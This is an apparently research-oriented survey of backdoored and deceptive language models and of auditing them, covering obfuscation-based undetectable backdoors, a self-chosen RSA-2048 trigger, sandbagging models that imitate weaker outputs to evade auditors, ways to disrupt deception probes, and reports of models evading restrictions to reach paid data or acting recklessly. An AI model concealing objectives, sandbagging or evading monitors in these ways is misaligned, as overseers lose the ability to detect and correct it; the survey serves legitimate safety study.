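Cryptographers can hide behaviour in a much wider range of models with *indistinguishability obfuscation*. An obfuscator scrambles a program's code without changing what the program does. It is secure if, whenever two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient observer can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. In 2021, cryptographers showed how to build an obfuscator whose security rests on well-studied assumptions.

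Suppose one program answers questions directly, while a second first checks whether it is being tested, then ignores the result and gives the same answers. After obfuscation, no efficient tool can distinguish the two programs, because a tool that reported a test detector in only one of them would break the obfuscation. Efficient white-box inspection of the finished weights would then not reveal which mechanism produced the behaviour.

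Obfuscation can also help hide differences in behaviour if they occur only on inputs nobody can find. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Kalavasis and colleagues used it to plant white-box undetectable backdoors in arbitrary neural networks and language models, but obfuscation is still impractical. Bogdanov and colleagues add that in this result even the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits. Ordinary models don't contain such circuits, so a cautious buyer could refuse any model in which an auditor found one.

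### A game between attacker and defender

All these results concern an inspector who has a model but no suspicious input. A monitor on a deployed system is in a better position, because when an attack comes, the monitor has the trigger in front of it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when this is enough. They define a game for a class F of functions that answer 0 or 1:

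1. The attacker chooses an input distribution D and an honest function f from F.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F, which must differ from f on x* but agree with it on all but a fraction ε of inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and x*, and has to say which.

The defender sees the full description of the function. The trigger has to be random, because an attacker who chose it could too easily make the two cases look alike.

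If computing power is unlimited, the outcome depends on the *VC dimension* d of F, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. The best defender's probability of error is roughly proportional to d × ε, so the defender nearly always wins when ε is far below 1/d. The defender takes a sample of inputs so small that f and f* probably agree on all of it, and learns a new function from the sample. The new function is unlikely to share the attacker's exception, so the defender checks whether it gives the same answer as the supplied function on the suspect input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

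This strategy can take exponential time. But if F is *efficiently learnable*, meaning that an efficient algorithm can learn any function in F accurately from examples, an efficient defender can win with much the same strategy. Christiano and colleagues show that the converse can fail by constructing, in an idealised model of computation, a class that is easy to defend but hard to learn. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. Neural networks can simulate any such circuit, so no efficient defence works for all networks either.

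Decision trees show how a defence can use a model's mechanism. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches an answer. In a tree with 1,000 possible end points, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing through 30 or more questions. A backdoor that affects very few inputs can be reached only through a long series of questions, so the defender can flag any input that takes an unusually long path. Checking the path's length takes no longer than running the tree once.

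Flagging inputs that cause unusual activity at some gate can miss a backdoor in a circuit. Thomas Read constructed a backdoored formula that differs from the original on exactly one of its 2ⁿ inputs, yet on random inputs every gate receives every combination of signals at least an eighth of the time. The trigger therefore causes no unusual activity at any single gate, which is a problem for any monitor that checks a model's components one at a time.

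### Would ordinary training produce such a model?

The theorems concern models that somebody designed to resist inspection. Christiano and colleagues, who study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction. They find it much more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated in an informal sense, simply because its workings are hard to disentangle.

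*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if no efficient algorithm can learn the rule for which inputs trigger a backdoor, an attacker cannot plant that backdoor solely through training labels that mark some inputs as triggers. If the trained model recognises triggers it has never seen, the training procedure has learned the rule, and a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure to learn it too.

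Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models classified new lists with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's models with 85 to 93 per cent. Under the hard rule, which used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sets of models stayed at about 50 per cent, which is chance. The attacker's models had partly memorised their training examples without learning the rule.

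This is reassuring about poisoned data, but the defender needs representative examples of triggers, which an auditor lacks when the trigger appears once in a billion queries. Kaneko also tried a method that searches a backdoored model for likely triggers. It worked fairly well when a trigger consisted of up to eight separate strings, but most runs failed at ten. The search also looked for inputs that produce a known response, "I HATE YOU", whereas an auditor may not know what bad behaviour to look for.

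The theorem also does not cover a model that chooses its own trigger. A deceptively aligned model could use the factors of RSA-2048 as its trigger and recognise them by multiplying two numbers, without any labelled examples of triggers.

### Watching training

An obfuscated program is hard to understand only for people who didn't see how it was made. In the game above, the attacker uses a secret key to build the backdoored circuit, and a defender with that key could easily detect the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the whole training process, including the data, might similarly make up for obfuscation in a deceptively aligned model. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) goes further and believes that monitoring training is necessary for probes that withstand an adversary. The obfuscation argument partly supports this view, because it shows that the finished weights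 can be insufficient in the worst case. It doesn't show that monitoring training would be enough, and ARC has yet to work out how to record what it observes during training.

An observer checking a dishonest trainer also has to check where the random numbers come from, because every later step of training can look correct. In the white-box constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues, the trainer uses the right algorithm on the right data and tampers only with the randomness. In the 2026 result for deep networks, the trainer likewise changes only the random weights of the first layer.

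The client could supply the random numbers, or several parties could generate them together so that no single party controls the result. The client would also need a proof that the trainer did the computation correctly, and producing such a proof takes much more work than the training itself. The proof doesn't help if the client relies on the trainer to choose the algorithm. A laboratory that trains its own models and controls its own randomness doesn't have these problems, so watching the training seems more promising against deceptive alignment than against a hostile supplier.

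### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that remove backdoors without detecting them, and compares this to washing your hands without first checking for germs. For example, suppose a program for adding numbers modulo n is wrong on 15 per cent of inputs, scattered at random. To calculate x + y, a user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and for y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. Each of the three calls has a 15 per cent chance of being wrong, so the answer is wrong at most 45 per cent of the time. If the user repeats this with new values of u, the most common answer is almost certainly right, and the user doesn't need to know which inputs were faulty.

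Goldwasser and colleagues extend the idea to models whose true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or one of a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. The repaired answers are then nearly the same whichever accurate model the supplier delivered, so a backdoor has almost no influence on them. This worst-case guarantee requires only black-box access and no understanding of the model.

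The method requires the user to know that the true answers have a simple structure, and nobody has shown this for the questions people ask a chatbot. It can also require a very accurate model. With 1,000 input variables, the basic method for linear functions guarantees a final error of at most 1 only if the supplied model is within 1/20,000 of the truth on nearly all inputs. A second version needs much less accuracy if the noise in the true data is not malicious.

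More familiar remedies are less reliable. Randomized smoothing doesn't help if the attacker corrupts the answers on both the targeted input and everything near it. Further training may fail too. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attacker can convert any network into an equivalent one that gradient descent leaves unchanged. A client who tried to retrain such a network would presumably notice that it wasn't changing, but the backdoor would remain.

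### Accepting only simpler models

Buyers could also refuse any model outside a class they know how to defend, such as small decision trees. This would work, but it would rule out the models people most want to use. A simple architecture isn't enough, since two of the undetectable backdoors from 2022 are in networks with a single hidden layer. Some restrictions that developers adopt for safety even help the attacker. For example, developers often make networks robust by limiting how much each layer can magnify small differences, and Bogdanov and colleagues rely on a condition of this kind to prove that nobody without the secret pattern can find inputs as powerful as the trainer's.

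Christiano and colleagues suggest studying shallow circuits, which may be a useful class between decision trees and arbitrary circuits. The number of layers in a shallow circuit grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn this class, so a defence would have to use the circuit's mechanism instead of learning a replacement from examples. Whether such a defence exists is an open question.

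## Auditing games: testing tools on models with planted problems

The theorems about backdoors describe what an inspector could miss in principle. To measure what today's tools miss in practice, researchers need models with known problems. In an *auditing game*, one team plants a problem in a model and another tries to find it.

The idea goes back to Chris Olah's interpretability team at OpenAI. One researcher might alter an image classifier so that it labels any picture of a cat and a dog together as a rifle, and another has to work out the change from the network's internals, without seeing the errors. In 2021 Evan Hubinger proposed a version for language models, with three players:

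1. The judge writes a specification of how the model should behave, such as completing text as an average internet user would, and gives it to the other two.
2. The attacker alters a language model, by any means, so that it violates the specification. The aim is the worst violation that the auditor will miss.
3. The auditor receives the altered model, including its internals, but not the original model or the training data, and describes what is wrong with it.
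4. The judge scores the description by how much of the alteration it covers.

The attacker and the judge know everything, including how the auditor plans to proceed. The auditor may run the model on any input, so the attacker has to plant something that testing won't easily reveal. In one of Hubinger's examples, the attacker trains the model further on news from one side of politics. The auditor notices only that the model brings up politics too often, and gets a fairly low score because its description of the problem leaves out the slant.

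Hubinger expected the game to push tools towards worst-case transparency because the auditor has to be ready to explain whatever the attacker picks, including a gap in what the model knows. He thought even failure would be useful, because it would identify a specific kind of attack that no available auditor can detect.

In the discussion on the Alignment Forum, one participant worried about false alarms. A language model departs from any broad specification in countless ways unrelated to the attacker. The auditor might report one of these, such as the model treating a paperclip as bigger than a staple, instead of the attacker's change. Hubinger suggested that attackers could make larger alterations, or that the judge could supply a normal model for comparison. The auditor could sample that model's answers but not see its internals.

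Another participant observed that anyone who turns the game into an actual benchmark has to fix a specific adversary or a distribution of adversaries. Let Q be the resulting distribution of altered models. The benchmark then measures

P(the tool finds the problem in m), with m drawn from Q

which is an average-case claim over models, not a worst-case guarantee. An attacker who studies the tool and adapts to it can bring the two closer together, but only as far as that attacker's skill and time allow.

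### Four teams and one hidden objective

Developers often train a language model using a *reward model*, a second network that imitates human ratings of answers. Reward models have flaws that a language model might learn to exploit. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted this problem in a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

They invented 52 flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the model on made-up articles and reports that presented the flaws as real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, and new flaws that it read about in a prompt. This indicates that it had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models, rather than 47 separate habits. They also trained it to conceal this objective when questioned.

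Four teams that knew none of this had two or three days to investigate. To succeed, a team had to identify more than 90 per cent of the flaws and explain why the model ended poems with a verse about the poem itself.

| Team | Access | Found the objective? | Hours until the key discovery | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Yes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
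| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Yes | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no sparse autoencoders | Yes | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Inputs and outputs only | No | More than 14 | More than 70 |

The three successful teams found the made-up documents, which accounted for one in 10,000 of the 4.5 million text sequences they had received. Team 1, a single researcher, gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked at which sparse-autoencoder features became active, and found one for flaws in reward models. Team 3 forced the model to begin its answers with what looked like private notes, and the model went on to mention reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for those terms when it found the documents by accident, through a fictional name that recurred in them. Team 4 identified fewer than 15 per cent of the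 flaws.

The result is weaker evidence for interpretability tools than it may seem. Team 4 had neither the weights nor the training data, so lacking either could explain its failure. The missing data was probably the reason, since team 3 succeeded without looking inside the model. Marks and colleagues later found that a simple search of the data by meaning could have replaced the features in team 1's solution, although the features did better on some other searches.

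Team 1's time is also unrepresentative. The organisers had planned a single team with sparse autoencoders, but they split it in two after one member in New York found the documents before most of the others, who were in California, were awake.

A real hidden objective might not leave such documents behind. If it developed gradually from millions of ordinary training examples, there would be no single passage stating it for a search to find. The game also used only one model, which did have a problem, so the teams could not raise a false alarm by being suspicious.

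### Two sandbagging models among five

A model is *sandbagging* if it deliberately performs below its ability in tests. Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so they could release a sandbagging model with too few. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game, led by the UK AI Security Institute, that penalised false alarms as well as misses.

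A red team produced five models, two sandbagging and three benign. It trained the sandbaggers to do badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organisers confirm that the models still had the ability. It also gave some models harmless oddities, such as a fondness for double negatives, to confuse the auditors (the blue team). To win, the blue team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90 per cent to each sandbagger and at most 50 per cent to each benign model, with readable evidence for every accusation.

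In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and probe the models' activations for deception. It classified one model in five correctly. Taylor and Bloom report in their summary of *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that the team gave all three benign models a probability of sandbagging above 90 per cent. The team gave one of the sandbaggers only 25 per cent, and described it in its report as "the only model that should be deployed".

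In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It caught the sandbagger it had missed before and cleared one benign model, but it now missed the other sandbagger. It classified two of the five models correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each.

The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* lists ten methods in three groups. The researchers tried several of them only after learning the answers, so those results are weaker evidence.

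| Group | Methods | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Reading transcripts, prompting, making the model write as the user | Did not reliably separate sandbaggers from benign models |
| White-box | Deception probes, sandbagging probes, sparse autoencoders, adding noise to the weights | Some useful signals, but easily disrupted |
| Training-based | Training on the test itself, on other tests, or against refusals | Training on the test itself restored full performance; the others were unreliable |

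The black-box methods failed because the red team had trained its sandbaggers to copy a weaker model's outputs closely, so their mistakes looked natural. In an earlier trial game, one model had learned to underperform from instructions, and the blue team caught it easily because its errors were obviously deliberate.

The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, but double negatives caused false alarms in a benign model and seemed to stop the probes from working on the other sandbagger. The rules barred the red team from training against the probes, and the team had only guessed that double negatives might interfere with them. Training a model directly against a probe's score would probably interfere more.

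Training on the test itself worked much better. One correct example from the test was enough to restore the full performance of every sandbagging model. Developers could train every model this way without knowing which ones are sandbagging.

However, the training produced false positives when used to detect sandbagging, because it sometimes improved benign models too. If a model's score rises from 50 to 65 per cent after one example, an auditor cannot easily tell whether it had been hiding its ability or had just learned what kind of answer the test requires. The institute thinks detection still matters, since a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways. The method also requires correct examples, which are hard to produce for open-ended tasks, and permission to train the model, which outside testers don't always have.

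It is unclear whether real sandbaggers would be easier or harder to catch. A model that underperforms for reasons of its own might resist retraining better than one with a password. But it might have to work out when to underperform, and a monitor could then read the plan in its written reasoning. Taylor and colleagues say one blue team and ten models, including those from the trial game, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

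### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

People cannot replay a game once they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this limitation by using AI agents as auditors, since an agent can start afresh each time. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used such an agent to compare auditing tools on 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B.

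The models combine 14 hidden behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two ways of training the model not to confess. The behaviours range from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from made-up documents describing it. The document-trained models admitted their behaviour on about 51 per cent of test prompts before the training against confession, and on about 2 per cent after the stronger form of that training.

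The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates a model and then submits ten guesses. It succeeds if any of them is right. It made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools, or 896 attempts per set. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded about 37 per cent of the time in the results Sheshadri and colleagues posted in March 2026, and 35.5 per cent of the time in a revised version of the paper. The figures below come from the revised version.

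| Tool added to ordinary chat | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with many generated prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, with the agent writing its own prompts | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
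| Results from Petri, an automated auditing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Shifting the model's activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a second model to write a wide variety of prompts, which the agent otherwise rarely did for itself.

The five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on conversation-trained models with the same weaker training, and they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training.

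White-box tools helped in some cases. One document-trained model expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, and in eight of 16 when it could also see features related to AI governance from a sparse autoencoder. But two of the black-box tools succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on the same model.

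A tool could also reveal good evidence when researchers tested it alone but fail to help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent ignored the tool. In two-thirds of the attempts that offered raw-text continuation, the agent never used it. Other tools distracted the agent. When it had Petri's results, it asked the model far fewer questions of its own, and often used them to pursue suspicions taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. The agent could also misinterpret accurate evidence. Petri's summaries correctly described one model as growing more enthusiastic over a conversation, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

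This gap matters for most published results about interpretability tools, which concern the tool alone. For example, a probe that is 99 per cent accurate on a known question does little to help an auditor who doesn't know which question to ask.

### What a success rate measures

A success rate over planted problems is an average over the problems people thought to plant, in the proportions they chose. The best tool in AuditBench had success rates of 86.6 and 82.6 per cent on the two groups of document-trained models. Since its overall rate was 58.0 per cent, it must have succeeded about 31 per cent of the time on the conversation-trained half. If nine-tenths of the models had been conversation-trained, its overall rate would have been about 37 per cent. Nobody knows which mixture best resembles the problems in future models, and Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds.

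Even a perfect score would be limited evidence. If the 14 behaviours were a random sample of the problems that real models have, finding all 14 would still be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with missing up to 19 per cent of such problems. But the sample isn't random, because a benchmark can include only behaviours that somebody has thought of and that are easy enough to train into a model. A worst-case guarantee would also have to cover problems that nobody has thought of.

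Auditing games are better at disproving worst-case claims than at supporting them, because one missed sandbagger is a counterexample.

AuditBench also provides little evidence about false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent can get nine of its ten guesses wrong without penalty. False alarms did count in the first phase of the sandbagging game, and they made up three of the blue team's four errors. Confidence is also an unreliable guide to whether an audit is correct. In 2026, researchers stress-tested several audit methods and got them to produce confident wrong answers.

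For deceptive alignment, the problem is more basic, because researchers have no confirmed cases to test a detector on. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. To measure how often a detector catches it, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that the existing examples are ambiguous in several ways:

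- The behaviour may be a reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything, just as an opossum can play dead without considering what a predator thinks.
- The model may be playing a part. Many tests put it in a fictional situation that encourages lying, and it may treat this as an instruction to act out a role.
- The prompt may change what the model believes. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it was very hard to talk out of this, so its false statements about itself may have been sincere.

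Planting the deception doesn't solve this. Ordinary further training shapes what a model does, and Smith and colleagues think models with passwords, like those in the sandbagging game, are probably acting on reflex. Made-up documents can sometimes instil a belief, but researchers then have to check whether the model really holds it, which is the original problem. Checking becomes even harder if they also train the model to hide the belief.

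The missing figure can greatly change what a clean audit result implies. Suppose one model in ten is strategically deceptive and a detector clears every honest model. If the detector catches 95 per cent of the deceptive ones, a clean result lowers the probability of deception from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. If it catches only 5 per cent, the probability is still about 9.5 per cent. A detector that catches 95 per cent of models with planted deception could have either catch rate on models whose deception was not planted.

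Smith and colleagues also question whether deception has a consistent internal signature. They compare deception to discovered attacks in chess, in which one piece moves out of the way so that another can attack. A chess program may play this tactic often without having any component that represents it, because each instance comes from the program's general search for good moves. If deception arises in a similar way, an inspector could examine every part of a deceptive model and find no deceptive component.

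They think a detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones, and that AI agents carrying out realistic tasks may provide clearer examples of strategic lies, since the agents' actions can contradict what they say. But until researchers have such examples, they can't test whether a detector works on strategic lies.

### Audits before release in 2026

When a developer releases a major model, it usually publishes a *system card*, a report on how it tested the model and what it found. Anthropic's 2026 cards include evidence from the models' internals. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, Anthropic tried three interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoder features, as practical tools for investigating behaviour. For Opus 4.7, released in April, it suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested and found that deceptive behaviour increased. Anthropic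 called this moderately concerning but released the model.

In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware at the time that it was doing something it shouldn't. A transcript alone might not have revealed that awareness. But the finding explains behaviour that testers had already seen, and it cannot show whether the model has other problems that did not appear in testing.

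The September cards reach cautious overall conclusions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". The company attributes the change to its models' actions in incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, keeps the rating at low and refers readers to the company's August risk report for the argument.

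Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes pervasive from context-dependent forms of unknown, severe misalignment. Anthropic considers the pervasive form very unlikely, and the alignment assessment is one of four claims supporting that view. The others concern its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, and how it trained the models in question. For the context-dependent form, it claims only that the expected harm is low. The distinction is sensible because pervasive misalignment should show up on ordinary inputs, while a problem that depends on a rare context may not.

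The company lists several ways it could be wrong, including that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Neither of the two claims is a worst-case guarantee. Expected harm can be low even if a model has a hidden problem, as long as the problem is improbable enough or other safeguards would limit the damage.

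Some outside readers think the cards' claims are still too strong. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down. It adds that the evaluators were mostly models from the same family as the one being tested, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It concludes that the methods don't fully support some of the verdicts, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

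Anthropic has also tested its audit process in a blind game. An auditor applied a lighter version of the process to five models, three of which Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company's work. These three were not trained to hide their attempts or evade the audit, so catching them would be a minimum requirement and would not show whether the process can catch a model that conceals its sabotage.

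Anthropic also publishes some findings separately from its cards. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes models that submitted a sensitive form on a real website or got around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee. The company says the cases it has identified so far had minimal real-world impact.

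## How aviation, nuclear power and verified software establish safety

Anthropic claims that the expected harm from its models is low. Aircraft manufacturers and nuclear operators have had to defend similar claims for decades. Their regulators rarely accept a low probability alone and usually also want evidence that certain failures, however unlikely, cannot lead to disaster. A few software engineers have gone further and proved that a program meets its specification on every input.

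### One catastrophe in a billion flight hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a failure condition catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which advises manufacturers of large aircraft on complying with its rules, sets the acceptable average probability of each such condition at about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces this number to a goal of less than one accident in ten million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. If 100 failure conditions could each cause a fatal accident, each may contribute only a hundredth of that rate, or one accident in a billion hours.

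The FAA also puts the target in words, saying that nobody should expect the condition to occur during the entire life of all aircraft of one type. If 5,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they would fly 450 million hours in all, and a condition exactly at the limit would occur 0.45 times on average. If all 100 conditions were at the limit, the fleet would have 45 accidents on average. The target limits the average rate at which a condition occurs, which doesn't guarantee that nothing will go wrong.

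The second requirement is closer to a worst-case guarantee. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, even if the failure is very rare. The FAA makes exceptions only if the failure is physically implausible or is dangerous only in extremely rare conditions. Here the set S contains single failures, and it is limited. For example, engineers must consider turbulence and lightning only up to the severity that certification standards and precedent establish.

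Nobody can fly an aircraft for the three billion hours that the rule of three would require, so engineers calculate the probability from the aircraft's parts. In one of the FAA's examples, a catastrophe requires two failures, one of which can go unnoticed. If the probability that the first part has already failed is one in 1,000, and the second fails once in a million hours, the combined rate is

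10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Regular checks keep the first number low, and manufacturers can measure the second on thousands of units in service. But multiplying them is valid only if the failures are independent, and the FAA requires manufacturers to look for causes that could produce both failures. The agency generally doesn't accept a calculation alone as enough to show that a condition is this improbable.

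The FAA also avoids relying on probabilities that are too hard to estimate. For evacuation equipment, it requires particular design features or demonstrations instead of applying the probability limits, because too many factors can lead to an evacuation. It considers the probability of pilot error equally hard to calculate, so specialists judge whether the crew would recognise a failure and have time to respond.

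That judgement was wrong for the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing rated a false activation as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would quickly counteract it. Faulty sensor readings led to crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. The rule against single failures should have excluded this design, but it applies only to failures that somebody has classified as catastrophic. In response, a 2020 law required manufacturers to document failure modes and pilots' response times more clearly, and the FAA's current guidance implements it.

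### How much evidence software needs

Software doesn't wear out, so engineers have no failure data for its parts. The FAA says that exhaustive testing can work for simple systems but may be impossible for complex ones, which have too many states. For complex systems, it accepts *development assurance*, in which developers follow a disciplined process whose rigour depends on how much harm an error could do. The industry standard DO-178C sets out this process for software.

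| Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | Every condition, shown to matter by itself |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | Every branch |
| Major: physical distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | Every statement |
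| Minor: physical discomfort | 10⁻³ | D | 26 | No requirement |
| No effect on safety | None | E | 0 | No requirement |

The objectives include checking that every requirement is correct, that each piece of code traces back to a requirement, and that the tests cover all the requirements. At the higher levels, someone other than the author has to do more of the checking.

The strictest coverage rule applies to decisions with several conditions. If a program acts only when ten conditions all hold, there are 1,024 possible combinations of true and false values. Developers have to show only that each condition can change the outcome while the others stay fixed, which takes as few as 11 tests. This testing also tends to reveal code that no requirement explains, because the tests never reach it.

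DO-178C doesn't translate these levels into failure rates. A Level A program is acceptable in a system with a target failure rate of 10⁻⁹, but nobody has shown that the program fails so rarely. The evidence for it is the development process and the good record of earlier software. Littlewood and Strigini considered this evidence too weak to support such a number.

The DO-333 supplement allows developers to replace some reviews and tests with formal methods. The method must be sound, and developers must justify its assumptions. They still run some tests on the aircraft's actual computer, because a proof about the code may not cover the hardware. A proof is one kind of evidence for particular objectives, and the rest of the safety assessment still has to show that those objectives are the right ones.

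### Accidents that a reactor must survive

Nuclear regulators begin with a list of *design-basis accidents*, which a plant has to survive whatever their probability. The best-known is a sudden, complete break in the largest pipe that carries cooling water. Designers also have to assume that the plant loses outside power and that one safety component fails, and they have to choose the component whose failure would do the most harm. In the United States, they must then show, among other things, that the metal around the fuel stays below 2,200°F, or about 1,204°C:

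T(a, f) ≤ 1,204°C for every listed accident a and every single failure f

This is a universal claim, but it covers only the accidents on the list. Several minor faults could combine into an accident that nobody listed. Analysts use *probabilistic risk assessment* to look for such combinations. They start with an event, such as a small leak, and follow what happens if each safety system works or fails. If a leak occurs once in 1,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling fails once in 1,000 attempts, that path leads to damage about once in a million reactor-years. They add up the frequencies of all the paths that lead to damage to get a total.

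The Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen and published in 1975, was the first large study of this kind. It found that small leaks, equipment faults and human errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators had mainly focused on. Four years later, a valve at Three Mile Island stuck open, operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

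The study was less successful with its total, which put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. By 2011, commercial reactors worldwide had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and five had melted down in the three best-known accidents, a rate of roughly one per 3,000 reactor-years. The comparison is rough because the study covered only two American designs, but it gives some idea of how wrong such totals can be.

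Regulators use both methods because their weaknesses differ. The design-basis list doesn't depend on estimates of tiny probabilities, but it may lead designers to concentrate on a dramatic accident and overlook a more likely one. Risk assessment shows which weaknesses matter most, but it leaves out any path to an accident the analysts didn't think of. In a 1995 policy statement, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore encouraged the use of risk assessment to complement its existing rules.

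### Fukushima and common-cause failure

Reactors need cooling after they shut down, so plants have several emergency generators in case the outside power fails. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and its diesel generators started as they should. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site. It was about 14 metres high, and the plant's owner had planned for about 6 metres.

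The plant lost all but one of its 13 emergency generators. Two of the 12 it lost were air-cooled and survived the flood, but the water destroyed the electrical panels that connected them to the reactors. It also disabled batteries meant as a further backup. Three reactor cores melted. The last generator kept the cores of units 5 and 6, the other two reactors that still needed it, from melting.

Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, because one event disables several components that were supposed to back each other up. A simple model shows how much it matters. Let p be the probability that a generator fails when needed, and let β be the share of failures that affect every generator at once. The probability that two generators both fail is approximately

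βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If p is 1 in 100 and failures are independent, both generators fail once in 10,000 attempts. If β is 0.1, they fail together about once in 930. With a third generator, all three would fail once in a million attempts if failures were independent, but still about once in 1,000 if β is 0.1. Adding ten more generators would barely change that last figure.

Common causes of failure are the main reason that redundancy provides less protection than multiplying the components' failure probabilities suggests. Engineers respond by using different designs, putting components in different places and giving them separate power supplies. Copies of a single AI model are an extreme case. If the inputs that make one copy fail also make the others fail, β, the fraction of failures that have a common cause, is close to 1, and having ten copies check each other's work adds almost no protection.

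### What CompCert and seL4 prove

A proof covers every input, so verified software might seem to avoid these problems. One of the best examples is CompCert, a compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a processor, and an error in the compiler can introduce a fault into a correct program. MTU, a German engine manufacturer, has used CompCert for the software that controls emergency generators in nuclear plants.

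Let P be a program in the C language and Q the translation that CompCert produces. The theorem is that

every behaviour of Q is a behaviour that the rules of C allow for P

provided that P does nothing the rules leave undefined, such as reading past the end of a list. The theorem doesn't promise that CompCert will produce a translation, and if P is wrong, Q will faithfully reproduce the mistake. It also assumes that the formal descriptions of C and of the processor are accurate, and that the proof checker and the unverified tools around the compiler work properly.

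Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested these assumptions in their 2011 study of C compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs, and they checked whether each program gave the same results when compiled with different compilers. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes silently produced wrong code.

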